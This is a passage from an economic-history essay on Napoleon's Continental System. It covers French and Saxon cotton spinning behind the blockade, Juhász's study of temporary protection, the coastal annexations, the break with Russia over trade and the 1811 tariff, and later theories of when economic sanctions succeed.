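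The main remaining incentive for allies to enforce the blockade was that their manufacturers gained from the absence of British competitors. That was enough in Saxony, but not in Holland or Prussia, where shipowners or grain exporters mattered more. Berg enforced the rules only because Frenchmen ran it, and its people revolted in early 1813.

Better trade terms with France would have helped in Berg and the other German states, whose manufacturers wanted access to the French market and competed with Britain's. Such terms might not have changed every ally's behaviour, because selling more cloth in Paris would not have restored Dutch shipowners' trade with the Indies.

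### Cotton behind the blockade

Cotton manufacturers were the System's clearest winners. Before the blockade, France had fallen far behind Britain in spinning. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, against some 18,000 in Britain. Spies had brought back plans of the newer machines, but spinners learned much of the trade only by practising it, and British law forbade skilled workers to emigrate. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

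The 1806 ban on foreign cotton cloth and the blockade that followed gave French firms a market almost to themselves. When Napoleon decorated the calico printer Oberkampf, he told him that they were both fighting the British, "but your war is the best". Ghent, in annexed Belgium, had been a "dead town" before Liévin Bauwens opened a spinning mill there in 1801. At its peak the town was said to have fifty factories and ten thousand cotton workers. Mulhouse, in Alsace, specialised in printed cottons, and its population grew by 41 per cent between 1800 and 1810.

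The same blockade deprived these factories of raw cotton. During 1808 the price in Ghent rose from 5.25 francs a half-kilogram to 11 or 12, then fell to 6 or 7. Bauwens's workforce fell from 1,269 on 1 May to 230 on 1 November. That year the prefect of the Aube reported that the closing of the mills at Troyes had left 10,000 people destitute. Spinning mills lost about a third of their workers in 1811, after the crisis of 1810, and many stopped altogether in 1813.

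Napoleon was uneasy that the cotton industry depended on an overseas crop. He offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax, which grew in France, and in January 1811 he banned cotton goods from his palaces.

### A natural experiment in protection

Heckscher thought that much of this growth could not survive foreign competition, while Crouzet thought that the blockade had helped countries such as France to adopt machine spinning early. Their views bear on the infant-industry argument, which holds that a new industry can become competitive if a government shields it for a time from established foreign rivals. Economists have long disputed this argument. It is hard to test because governments usually protect a whole country at once, and often choose industries that might have succeeded anyway.

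Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, avoided both problems by comparing parts of France that the blockade protected to very different degrees. Napoleon did not design the blockade to help cotton spinners. French forces guarded the Channel and North Sea coasts fairly well, while British goods entered southern Europe through Gibraltar, Malta and, from 1808, rebellious Spain. Northern France was close to London by sea, but British yarn now had to take a long detour to reach it. The route to the south changed far less.

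Her 2015 working paper explains how she measured this. She used *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, to identify which ports had ships sailing to and from Britain between 1787 and 1814. She then calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the wars. Transport by sea was much cheaper than by land, so she counted each kilometre at sea as 0.15 of a kilometre on land. Measured this way, the average distance to London rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055.

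To measure the size of the industry, she collected officials' reports on the number of spindles, the parts of a machine that each twist one thread. The French Empire had about 380,000 in 1803 and 1.4 million in 1812. She compared 88 departments in the two years using the equation

S = α + δ + γ ln D + ε,

where S is a department's spindles per thousand inhabitants and D its effective distance from London. The term α captures everything about a department that did not change, δ captures changes common to all of them, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient γ shows how strongly extra distance, and therefore protection, went with extra spindles.

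Her main estimate of γ is 33.11, which means that a department whose distance from London doubled gained about 23 more spindles per thousand people (33.11 × ln 2) than one whose distance stayed the same. Compared with a department a quarter of the way up the ranking by protection, one three-quarters of the way up gained about as many extra spindles as the average department had in 1812.

As a result, French spinning shifted north. In 1803 the two departments with the most spinning were around Lyon, and by 1812 the top two were on or near the Channel. Officials in the south reported bankruptcies, and some blamed foreign yarn.

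Juhász tested other explanations for the north's growth. Her result holds when she allows for fast streams, coalfields, literacy and nearby cities. Raw cotton became more expensive in both north and south, so its price cannot explain the difference. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition and had no new machines, did not shift in the same way.

To estimate the long-run effects, she used only the part of each department's 1812 spinning capacity that the change in distance predicts. One extra spindle in 1812 led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Departments with more spinning also had higher industrial output per head in 1860, but the effect had faded by 1896. France, a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, became a net exporter, and cotton made up 7.5 per cent of its exports by 1828.

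### How temporary was the protection?

The best-known objection is that French protection did not end with the blockade. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the anonymous economic historian Pseudoerasmus points out that France banned British cotton and woollen textiles until 1860 and then charged duties of 20 to 30 per cent. In the late 1850s a French cotton spinner produced about 40 per cent as much as a British one. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 per cent more, although French wages were more than a third lower. Many of the "mechanised" spindles of Napoleon's time were on hand-powered machines.

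This objection does not undermine the comparison between regions, because the later ban protected Lyon as much as Lille and so cannot easily explain why the north kept its lead. But it weakens the claim that a few years of protection made the French industry as a whole competitive. Juhász acknowledged the problem and looked at exports for that reason, but French exports could grow while the industry remained well behind Britain's. In reply to Pseudoerasmus, she conceded that French cloth could not compete with British cloth, but found it hard to see how the French would otherwise have moved into factory production so early.

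Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that many studies linking a place's distant past to its later fortunes use data with strong geographical trends, which can make chance correlations look convincing. Juhász's measure has such a trend, weakening from the north-west of the Empire to the south-east. She adjusts her standard errors using a method that Conley devised, and her short-run result still holds when she allows the northern and southern halves to grow at different rates. Her long-run estimates are less reliable, because the change in distance predicts spinning capacity in 1812 less strongly than the usual rule of thumb requires. Her evidence that the industry stayed in the north is stronger than her evidence on how many later spindles each early one led to.

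A comparison between regions also cannot measure the gain to France as a whole. Some northern mills may have grown at the expense of southern ones, although this is unlikely to have been the main effect, because the total nearly quadrupled. Juhász does not recommend copying the policy widely. She told Smith (2018), in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, that such arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier".

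### Saxony's spindles

Saxony's cotton spinning grew even faster, although it had no access to the French market. The number of spindles on mules, the machines best suited to fine yarn, rose from 13,200 in 1806 to 255,900 in 1813, with a 59 per cent increase in the six months to Easter 1812 alone. British workers had helped to set up two large mills at Chemnitz in 1801, so the Saxons already knew how to use the machines when British yarn became scarce. They also paid less for raw cotton than the French did.

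The rest of the Saxon cotton industry did less well. By one historian's calculations, total production exceeded its 1805 level only in 1810. Muslin weaving declined because weavers could not get the finest British yarn, while output of plain calico, a coarser cloth, rose by nearly 40 per cent.

When British merchants returned openly to the Leipzig fair in the autumn of 1814, they could not sell anything. But British firms had been printing calico with engraved cylinders, while the Saxons still printed it slowly by hand. By 1817 the British had outcompeted them, and the Saxons adopted machine printing only in 1820. Heckscher concludes that protection helped spread techniques already in use but did not lead people to adopt new ones. Saxon spinning, which had used modern machines from the start, suffered only a slight setback when the blockade ended.

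In April 1814 the new French government abolished the high duties on raw cotton, and the stocks of manufacturers who had paid up to 8 francs a kilogram lost much of their value overnight. Crouzet blames this, rather than British competition, for the immediate collapse in France. He also finds that most German and Austrian cotton centres survived the difficult years that followed, and that some kept growing.

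### Did the System succeed as protection?

Ellis considers the System a failure both as a weapon against Britain and as an attempt to capture Europe's markets for France, but thinks historians should credit it with the industrial growth. In northern France that growth lasted for most of a century, but it is less clear that the System caused it. Napoleon had banned foreign cotton cloth nine months before the Berlin Decree, and he could have extended the ban to yarn while still letting American ships bring raw cotton. The blockade helped French spinners by making smuggled British yarn more expensive, but it also raised the price of their raw cotton to several times the price in Britain. A properly enforced ordinary import ban would have given them much of the same protection at a lower cost.

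The gains and losses also fell in different places. Ellis traces a lasting shift in the French economy from the Atlantic coast to the north-east, which the System reinforced but did not begin. Recent historians have looked more closely at individual towns and regions. *Revisiting Napoleon's Continental System* (Aaslestad and Joor, 2015) collects studies of how these places adapted to the restrictions.

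Marzagalli's comparison of Bordeaux, Hamburg and Livorno shows that some people did well even in ruined ports. Merchants, unlike dockers and shopkeepers, had partners abroad, early news of rule changes, and money for bribes. Robert Sloman, a Hamburg merchant who had moved to the Danish port of Tönning, made a net profit of £45,000 in 1807. In Livorno, a customs officer who earned 40 francs a month could make 200 or 300 by looking away for half an hour.

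After the wars, Bordeaux merchants turned from colonial goods to wine, and Hamburg merchants entered the newly opened trade with South America. Crouzet found that merchants in the Hanse towns and Trieste generally put their smuggling profits back into trade. In Basel, Strasbourg, Frankfurt and Essen, however, some smuggling profits went into factories and helped to finance the industries that grew up behind the blockade.

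## From closing ports to annexing countries, and the break with Russia

Few of Napoleon's allies gained enough from the blockade to enforce it willingly. He pressured them with threats, then with troops, and from 1808 he annexed one stretch of coast after another. By the end of 1810, French territory reached the Baltic. Russia held the most important coast he still did not control, and he invaded Russia in 1812.

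### Why one open coast mattered so much

A merchant sending coffee to Frankfurt used the cheapest route he could find, so the blockade could raise the price there only as far as the cheapest open route allowed:

price in Frankfurt ≈ price in London + cost of the cheapest open route.

Suppose, with invented figures, that freight, bribes and insurance for a kilogram of coffee sent to Frankfurt come to 2 francs through Holland, 3 through Hamburg and 5 through the Baltic. If Napoleon closes Holland, merchants switch to Hamburg and the price in Frankfurt rises by only 1 franc. Closing Hamburg too adds another 2 francs. The coffee stops arriving only when he closes the Baltic as well.

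Most of the benefit therefore depended on closing the last open ports, so Napoleon had a reason to continue after every success. But as he closed more ports, trade shifted to those still open, and the governments that held them had more to lose by obeying him.

Heckscher calls the result the "coast system". He thinks Napoleon kept extending his empire along the coast because he became convinced that nobody outside his direct authority would enforce the blockade. The table follows Heckscher's account.

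| Date | Coast | Previous ruler | What Napoleon did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1807–08 | Etruria, with the port of Livorno | A dependent monarchy | Occupied, then annexed it |
| 1808–09 | Rome and the rest of the Papal States | The Pope | Occupied, then annexed them |
| October 1809 | Trieste and the rest of Austria's coast | Austria | Annexed it after a war |
| March–July 1810 | Holland | His brother Louis | Annexed the south, then the rest |
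| December 1810 | Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck | Their own senates, under French occupation | Annexed them |
| December 1810 | The coast of Hanover | His brother Jérôme, king of Westphalia | Annexed it |
| Turn of 1810–11 | Oldenburg | A duke related by marriage to the tsar | Annexed it |
| January 1812 | Swedish Pomerania | Sweden | Occupied it |

Of the rulers who lost land in these annexations, only Austria had just fought a war against Napoleon. He took much of the remaining land from allies, dependants and his own brothers.

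### Portugal, Spain and Holland

Napoleon first invaded a country over the blockade in 1807, when he attacked Portugal, an old ally of Britain that bought £970,000 of British produce that year. He had demanded that Prince John, the regent, close his ports, declare war on Britain and confiscate British property. John closed the ports but hesitated over the confiscations. A French army marched across Spain and reached Lisbon on 30 November, a day after John and his court had sailed for Brazil with a British escort. The conquest hurt France, because Lisbon had been one of the main entry points for raw cotton. In September French manufacturers had warned that they might have to close their mills if Napoleon broke with the Portuguese and the Americans.

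Spain fits the pattern less well. It was already an ally, and the customs figures that Heckscher reprints show only £30,000 of British produce going there directly in 1807, so its coast was hardly a large gap. But the march to Lisbon had brought French troops into the country. In the spring of 1808 Napoleon used their presence to remove the Spanish royal family and make his brother Joseph king, and in May Spaniards rose against him. Recorded exports of British produce to Spain reached £860,000 that year and £2.4 million in 1809, although some of this was supplies for the British troops and the insurgents. Napoleon had opened a nearly closed coast to British trade, and he had to move soldiers from the North Sea coast to fight in Spain.

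In Holland, Napoleon tried several lesser measures before annexing the country. In September 1807 his gendarmes crossed into Louis's kingdom and carried off two citizens he suspected of smuggling. A year later he closed the frontier between France and Holland. In March 1810 he took the land south of the river Waal, and in July Louis abdicated and fled.

The annexations of December 1810 extended French territory along the whole North Sea coast and on to the Baltic at the mouth of the Trave. With Marshal Davout's troops stationed there, the blockade of that coast was effective for most of 1811, and trade moved further east, as expected if traders used the cheapest open route. Prussia, Mecklenburg, Sweden and Russia held the Baltic coast beyond the Trave, and only Russia was strong enough to refuse Napoleon openly.

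### What Alexander accepted at Tilsit

Tsar Alexander had joined the System after losing a war. His army lost 12,000 dead and wounded and almost 10,000 prisoners at Friedland, in East Prussia, on 14 June 1807. He asked for peace, met Napoleon on a raft at Tilsit on 25 June, and signed a treaty on 7 July.

Napoleon wanted an ally against Britain and offered Alexander mild terms, which Rey sets out in *Alexandre Ier, Napoléon et les relations franco-russes* (2011). Russia lost no territory, Prussia survived in reduced form, and Alexander could take Finland from Sweden. In return, he had to accept Napoleon's rearrangement of Germany and a new Polish state on his border, the Grand Duchy of Warsaw. He also had to side with France against Britain and join the blockade, although Britain accounted for more than half of Russia's foreign trade.

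Alexander never meant the alliance to last. He wrote to his sister Catherine that Napoleon took him for a fool, but that he who laughs last laughs best.

Russia declared war on Britain on 7 November 1807. According to *Anglo russkaya vojna 1807–1812 gg. i rossijskaya oficzialnaya pressa* (Kalendarova and Meshhenina, 2026), the two countries did almost no fighting, apart from a few clashes at sea. But in the last months of 1807 the Russians feared that a British squadron would enter the Baltic, and hurriedly prepared their main naval ports for an attack.

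### Hemp, tallow and paper roubles

Russia sold Britain materials that the British navy and factories used in bulk: hemp for rope, flax for sails, timber for ships, and tallow (melted animal fat) for candles, soap and greasing machinery. Valetov (2025), in *The Russian Empire Foreign Trade Dynamics*, calculates that in 1802–04 hemp made up 17.9 per cent of Russia's exports to all countries, grain 16.9, tallow 16.4, flax 10.7 and iron 5.9.

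British ships had carried a large part of these goods. Makarov (2025), who studied the dispatches of the Russian diplomat Prince Kurakin, blames much of Russia's difficulty in these years on its lack of a merchant fleet. Kurakin kept sending home proposals for improving trade within the rules of the blockade, but Alexander did not want to endanger the alliance by asking Napoleon to change those rules.

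Valetov reports that between 1805 and 1808 exports halved and imports fell by a factor of 2.6. The 1805 totals are calculated from these ratios. He converts his figures into silver roubles of 1840 to remove the effect of a falling currency.

| Measure | Before | 1808 | 1809 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exports, million silver roubles | about 56 (1805) | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| All imports, million silver roubles | about 42 (1805) | 16.0 | 19.5 |
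| Baltic exports, million silver roubles | 36 (1806), 29 (1807) | about 7 | – |
| Ships arriving at St Petersburg | 762 (1807) | 65 | – |

The blockade was not the only cause of the collapse in Russian trade in 1808. Trade had been shrinking since the wars resumed in 1805. In 1808 Russia was also fighting Sweden, the British fleet closed the Baltic to Russian trade, and the American embargo kept neutral ships at home. Troshin argues in *Russia in the Continental Blockade* (2015) that the break in trade with Britain was not the main reason for the collapse. Exports recovered by more than a fifth in 1809, when the British navy relaxed its control and American ships began to arrive, many of them at Archangel. Much of the damage in 1808 therefore came from being Britain's enemy at sea rather than from refusing British goods. Tilsit had committed Alexander to both, so he had little reason to care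 about the difference.

The paper rouble fell even further than trade did. It had been worth 78 to 80 silver kopecks from late 1802 to the summer of 1805, and it settled at 25 in November 1810. An importer who owed a foreign supplier 100 silver roubles needed about 127 paper roubles in 1805 and 400 in 1810.

The blockade reduced trade and therefore customs revenue, and Rey blames it for the rouble's fall and for the treasury's deficits of 126 million roubles in 1808 and 157 million in 1809. But the government was also paying for wars against Sweden, the Ottoman Empire and Persia, and it printed paper money to cover the deficits, so the rouble would probably have lost value even with the ports open.

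The loss of Russian supplies also hurt British buyers. In 1808 Britain imported 66 per cent less hemp, 60 per cent less tallow and 39 per cent less flax than the year before. If Napoleon had kept these goods from Britain for years, he might have made the British fleet harder to maintain, but he never pursued this as persistently as he tried to stop British exports.

### Six hundred ships and a tariff

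By 1810 Alexander was less willing to make sacrifices for the alliance. He asked Napoleon, without success, to allow more neutral shipping, especially American. He also declined to adopt the Trianon tariff on colonial goods.

The quarrel became open that autumn over about 600 merchant ships from Gothenburg that Napoleon wanted the Baltic governments to confiscate. Alexander let his officials seize ships with false papers but would not treat every neutral ship as British, because he depended on neutral ships for much of Russia's remaining trade. Napoleon was also asking him to be stricter than France, which was itself licensing American ships that autumn to bring in certain colonial goods. These ships carried certificates that French consuls wrote in cipher so that British captains could not forge them.

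On 31 December 1810 (19 December in the Russian calendar) Alexander issued a new customs tariff for the following year, along with rules for neutral trade. Heckscher and Valetov describe the main changes:

- Many finished goods, including cloth, remained banned, and officials were to destroy banned goods that they caught. Heckscher thinks Alexander borrowed this clause from Napoleon's Fontainebleau decree.
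- Materials that Russian factories badly needed could come in, among them yarn, dyes, wool, silk and raw sugar.
- Wine and some other important imports were legal only if they came by sea. French wine could reach Russia only by land, because the British navy was in the way.
- Wine from France and its allies paid twice the duty on wine from south-eastern Europe.
- Officials simplified the checks on ships' papers and relaxed their supervision of neutral carriers. American ships received preferential treatment.

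British goods and ships remained illegal. Napoleon still considered the tariff a hostile act, with good reason. It shut out French wine, and British shippers in the Baltic usually pretended to be American.

The tariff was mainly an attempt to deal with a trade crisis rather than a reply to the annexation of Oldenburg, which Napoleon had decided on about two weeks earlier. Makarov (2026), in *History of the creation of the tariff of 1811*, traces the first draft to 1809, when officials were already worried that Russia was importing more than it exported. Alexander's adviser Speransky then consulted the merchants and industrialists of St Petersburg in September 1810. By December, though, Alexander can hardly have minded annoying Napoleon. The tariff was due to lapse after a year, but Alexander renewed it with some changes early in 1812 (State Council file, *The case of the continuation of the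 European tariff, published in 1811*).

### Did Russia reopen trade with Britain in 1810?

Alexander's 1810 tariff left the ban on British trade in place, although many accounts say it reopened that trade, and Russia and Britain stayed formally at war for another eighteen months. The Russian Presidential Library's *Anniversary of conclusion of the Treaty of Orebro between Russia and England* states that Alexander authorised his representative in Stockholm, General Suchtelen, to begin formal peace talks on 24 June 1812, the day Napoleon's army invaded. The two countries signed the peace at Örebro, in Sweden, on 18 July. The treaty's second article, printed in Hansard that December, states that commerce between them "shall be re-established", which would make little sense if Alexander had already restored it in 1810.

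*Trade with the Enemy in the Scandinavian and Baltic Ports* concludes that these ports were never firmly closed, even when the System was most effective. During 1811 Alexander treated British shipping more and more favourably. In 1812 Russia exported coffee, sugar, cotton, indigo and spices worth about 6 million silver roubles, roughly a sixth of all its exports. It had not had such a trade before. Some of these exports must have followed the peace with Britain in July, but Valetov suspects that middlemen had moved their business to Russia from the German ports under French occupation. If he is right, Napoleon's annexations helped to create the Russian trade that Napoleon complained about.

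Russia therefore largely stopped enforcing the blockade after December 1810, but trade with Britain became legal only in July 1812.

### Poland, Oldenburg and rank

The alliance had begun to fail well before the tariff, partly for reasons unrelated to trade. When Austria went to war with France in April 1809, Napoleon called for the military help Alexander had promised. Alexander had 70,000 men on the Austrian border, but they did not cross it until June and seemed to be avoiding the enemy. Champagny, the French foreign minister, wrote that month that Napoleon no longer valued the alliance. The following winter Napoleon asked to marry Alexander's sister Anna, who was fourteen. Her family put him off, and he married an Austrian archduchess instead.

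Poland was a more serious dispute. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country between them by 1795, and Alexander feared that the Duchy of Warsaw would grow into a new Polish kingdom with a claim to Russia's share. In October 1809 Napoleon enlarged the duchy with land taken from Austria. His ambassador in St Petersburg, Caulaincourt, then signed a convention under which the kingdom of Poland would never be restored. Napoleon rejected the convention and offered to promise only that he would not help anyone else restore the kingdom, which Alexander found too vague.

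Napoleon said he was annexing the duchy of Oldenburg because it had become a depot for English contraband. This set him against Alexander's family, because the duke's son was married to Alexander's sister Catherine. It also took away lands that the treaty of Tilsit had restored to the duke. Napoleon offered the duke Erfurt in exchange, but both he and Alexander refused. In January 1811 Alexander wrote to Catherine, "It seems that blood must flow again."

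The disputes over Poland and Oldenburg explain why Alexander turned against Napoleon better than they explain why Napoleon attacked Russia, because in both Alexander wanted concessions that Napoleon could simply refuse. Napoleon, however, wanted Alexander's cooperation with the blockade and could not get it. In the summer of 1810 he told Kurakin, by then ambassador in Paris, that he would go to war with Russia on the day it made peace with England. He also worried about a Russian offensive, because early in 1811 Alexander considered attacking the Duchy of Warsaw first.

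Russia itself bought too little to justify a war. Its recorded imports from all countries in 1809 were worth roughly £3 million in silver, while British exports that year came to £66 million. British merchants would have lost little if Russia had bought nothing from them. Russia mattered because it was a route for British goods into central Europe, and because its treatment would show Prussia and Sweden what happened to a ruler who disobeyed.

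### What historians blame for the war

The Soviet historian Tarle gives trade the most weight. In *Napoleon's Invasion of Russia, 1812*, he argues that the failing blockade was Napoleon's main reason for war, and adds that French manufacturers and merchants wanted Alexander to change his tariff. Their wishes, though no doubt real, are weak evidence of what decided Napoleon, who invaded despite warnings from Caulaincourt, his brother Jérôme and several others close to him.

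Lieven, in *Russia Against Napoleon* (2010), treats the blockade and Poland as a single threat. He argues that the blockade Napoleon by then wanted would have ruined the finances on which Russia's independence rested, and that Napoleon could then have set up a strong Polish client state and shut Russia out of Europe. Russian spies had obtained an 1810 memorandum in which Champagny set out a similar strategy. Lieven thinks that giving in might have averted war for a time, and he takes seriously the Russians who hoped to outlast Napoleon, such as the diplomat Nesselrode, who had his spies report whether the emperor was still eating a good breakfast. The Kirk Center's review, *Russia Against Napoleon*, summarizes the French side of the argument: pressure to tighten the blockade undermined the alliance, and Napoleon eventually chose war to bring Russia completely under control.

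Rey emphasizes Napoleon's ambition more. Napoleon expected to win one decisive battle, force Alexander to capitulate, then defeat Spain and Britain and unite Europe under French direction. Fouché, his former police minister, recalled him saying that Spain would fall once he had destroyed English influence in St Petersburg. Paul Schroeder, in *The Transformation of European Politics, 1763–1848* (1994), goes further and argues that Napoleon could not accept lasting limits on his power or another great power as his equal. If so, some quarrel with Russia was likely whatever Alexander did about American ships.

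Lieven's explanation fits the order of events best. The tariff came too late to have started the conflict, since Napoleon had stopped trusting Alexander in 1809 and, according to Lieven, was preparing to invade from the middle of 1810. But his demands for a stricter blockade were older than the tariff, and they threatened Russia's finances, unlike the dispute about a princess. They also gave him a reason to control a country more than a thousand miles from Paris. Schroeder's view helps explain why Napoleon did not settle for an imperfect blockade in the Baltic. He had invited English smugglers to Gravelines and sold licences to his own merchants, so he evidently accepted exceptions when he granted them himself.

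### How the System came apart

The war with Russia began to weaken the blockade before the fighting started. In January 1812 Napoleon occupied Swedish Pomerania to close another piece of the Baltic coast, and Sweden openly deserted him as a result. He then withdrew Davout's corps from the North Sea for the Russian campaign, and enforcement slackened everywhere.

About 450,000 soldiers, only half of them French, crossed into Russia in June, and another 150,000 followed. Alexander had told Caulaincourt the year before that Napoleon would probably win the battles but would not get peace that way. "Our climate, our winter will make war for us," he said. Napoleon took Moscow in September, waited there for a peace offer that never came, and began his retreat in October. Rey estimates that little more than a tenth of the 600,000 men got home.

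Without that army Napoleon could no longer hold the coasts he had closed. Early in 1813 Hamburg and the Grand Duchy of Berg rose against the French. His troops put down both revolts, but he could no longer attend to customs posts. Prussia joined Russia in March and Austria followed in August. After his defeat at Leipzig in October he lost the rest of Germany, and the Dutch rebelled in November. Each change of side opened more ports and land routes to British goods, which made it pointless for the remaining allies to keep theirs closed. Even Frederick VI of Denmark, the most loyal of them, became more cautious.

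Napoleon still said at times that the System had shaken England's power. When the allied armies entered France in early 1814, large quantities of banned goods came in behind them. Napoleon abdicated in April, and the new government repealed the decrees almost at once.

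## When trade pressure can force a state to yield

Napoleon's blockade was a very large attempt at economic coercion, which means threatening or causing economic loss to make another party change its policy. Governments have tried it many times since, and the economists and political scientists who study the results largely agree on what it takes to succeed:

- The target cannot find other buyers or suppliers.
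- The sender, the state applying the pressure, loses less than the target or can bear its losses for longer.
- The other states whose help the sender needs go on helping.
- The demand is worth conceding, because holding out would cost more.

In rough terms, a target should yield when

C < L × T,

where C is what it would lose by conceding, L is what the pressure costs it each year, and T is the number of years it expects the pressure to last. Finding other buyers reduces L. A sender that is hurting itself, or losing its allies, reduces T.

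### How Napoleon's blockade scores

British exporters found other buyers in every year except 1811, and France lost a larger share of its income than Britain did. The coalition was weak from the start. Sweden's membership was a formality, and Tsar Alexander largely stopped enforcing the ban after December 1810. Napoleon himself sold permits to trade with Britain, which gave British ministers little reason to expect Europe to stay closed for another ten years.

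Napoleon's demand was the worst part of his plan. In the Berlin Decree he asked Britain only to leave private property alone at sea, but he wanted a peace that left him in control of the Continent, including the ports opposite the English coast. In April 1812 his foreign minister offered Lord Castlereagh terms that would have kept the "present dynasty" in Spain. Castlereagh replied that if this meant Napoleon's brother Joseph, Britain's promises to the Spaniards ruled it out, and the exchange went no further. British ministers also had to consider whether Napoleon would keep a treaty, since the last one, signed at Amiens, had lasted fourteen months.

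British taxes give some idea of how large C was, since much of the money was spent on avoiding such a peace. By the end of the wars, taxes took about ten times as much of national income as the disruption of trade did. A country paying that much to keep fighting was unlikely to stop just to avoid the much smaller loss from trade.

### Who depends on whom

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, gave the classic account of trade dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He wanted to explain how Germany had gained influence over south-eastern Europe in the 1930s, largely by buying its crops. He argued that trade strengthens a state in two ways. Through the "supply effect", it brings in useful goods, which a government can stockpile or arrange to buy from reliable partners. Through the "influence effect", it makes other countries need the trade,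 so the state gains power over them by being able to threaten to stop it.

The influence a state gains from trade depends on how much its partner benefits, how slow and painful the trade would be to replace, and how many people in the partner country have an interest in keeping it. The same trade can matter far more to one side than to the other. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these purchases made up less than 2 per cent of German imports, so Bulgaria had far more to lose if the trade stopped.

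Britain in 1805 was in a much safer position than Bulgaria. Even a perfect blockade would have left British merchants more than three-fifths of their market for British products. Only the trade in colonial goods depended mainly on Europe. Russia, by contrast, did more than half of its foreign trade with Britain but bought only a small share of British exports.

The blockade also put political pressure on the rulers who were supposed to enforce it. Russian landowners who sold hemp and tallow to Britain complained to Alexander, and Dutch shipowners complained to King Louis.

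Hirschman's approach also shows that Napoleon had leverage through Baltic hemp and timber, which the British navy could not quickly replace. But Napoleon thought that selling to Britain strengthened the seller, so he put most of his effort into stopping Britain's exports to the continent.

In an article on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen adds that international financial markets were in disarray when Hirschman was writing and have since become a major arena for this kind of pressure. Comparing how much two countries buy from each other is not enough to explain those markets' role.

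### Control of the hubs

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) start from the shape of the whole network. Each bank, port or computer is a node, and each regular connection between two of them is a tie. As a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because they can reach more partners that way, and a few nodes become hubs. Leaving a hub is difficult even for someone with a better alternative, because they would have to persuade many others to leave too.

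Their main example is SWIFT, a service based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. It grew from roughly 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016.

A state can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do so, it needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that control. The United States and its allies can do both with SWIFT if they agree. With the internet, the American government can collect information but lacks the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it could threaten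 foreign firms that had no presence in the country because they needed the American-centred financial system.

Napoleon controlled many endpoints of the trading network but none of its main hubs. To keep coffee out of Frankfurt, he had to close every port from which a merchant could send it, whereas the British navy could stop it in the Channel or off Gibraltar. Merchants from many countries also insured cargoes and settled debts in London. Farrell and Newman quote the historian Harold James on the years before 1914, when Britain's position gave its planners "unique insight into how and where global flows of strategic goods went". A century earlier, the thousands of licence applications that reached the Board of Trade each year must have given officials similar insight on a smaller scale.

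Even Napoleon's treasury used the British hub. Spain was to pay France 37 million francs in silver, but the silver was in Mexico and the British navy controlled the Atlantic. According to Heckscher, the Amsterdam bank Hope & Co. arranged the transfer with Barings in London and the Paris speculator Ouvrard. In 1807 British warships carried the silver from Vera Cruz to a European port on Napoleon's account. When Napoleon worried about the money, his treasury minister Mollien assured him that the enemy could be trusted with it.

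The British government had an almost ideal chokepoint but let the silver through. Insurers also covered enemy cargoes and promised not to cancel a policy because of a cargo's origin. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Britain had the hub but lacked the institutions, and often the wish, to cut the enemy off from it.

Their theory makes an exception for commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, where they do not expect hubs to matter. Sugar and cotton had many suppliers but do not fit the exception, because nearly all of both had to cross the sea, and the sea lanes served as shared infrastructure.

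By both accounts, Britain had more leverage than Napoleon, but that leverage did not make him give in either. Allied armies removed him. British ministers hardly tried to use their leverage to make him yield, because they wanted to sell to his subjects.

### How often economic pressure works

The failure of one blockade, especially one as large and ambitious as Napoleon's, is weak evidence about economic pressure in general. The best-known survey of a wider range of cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, which covers cases since 1914. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on two scales: how far the target did what the sender wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least 3 on both scales.

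The course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness* give the resulting success rate as 36 per cent in the 1985 edition and 34 per cent later. They also report that the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 115 cases in the 1990 edition and accepted only 5, or 4.3 per cent, as successes.

The gap comes mostly from different definitions of success. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demand and there was no better explanation for the concession. Of the 40 cases he checked, he thought force had settled 18, and he found no evidence in another 8 that the target had conceded. He excluded 6 because they were something other than sanctions, such as trade disputes, and judged 3 impossible to decide.

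Elliott replied that Pape's test was too strict, because governments often combine sanctions with other measures, and sanctions can help without winning alone. Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's stricter test is more relevant to Napoleon's plan, which raises the question of whether trade pressure can replace military victory. Elliott's is more useful to a government deciding whether to add sanctions to a campaign it is already running.

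The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* extended the work to 174 case studies. Its results support the idea that sanctions work more often when the demand is small. They succeeded about half the time when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, but only about a fifth of the time when it wanted to stop a military adventure.

These counts probably undercount successful threats. If both sides can foresee the outcome, a target that intends to give in should do so before sanctions begin. The sanctions that are imposed will then mostly fall on targets that have decided to hold out, so the success rate will understate how often economic pressure works. Hufbauer and his colleagues did count some threats, and newer databases collect them more systematically.

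Sanctions cause pain more easily than they get results. Yoto Yotov, one of the economists behind the Global Sanctions Database, told The New York Times (2022) that sanctions are "economically very, very painful" but do not necessarily achieve their goals. The United States was responsible for 42 per cent of the cases since 1950, so the modern record largely reflects what one very powerful economy could and could not achieve.

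The Napoleonic Wars also allow a comparison between cases, because other governments were using economic pressure in the same years.

| Pressure | Could the target trade elsewhere? | Did the sender lose less? | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon on Britain, 1806–14 | Yes, except in 1811 | No | Peace on his terms | Refused |
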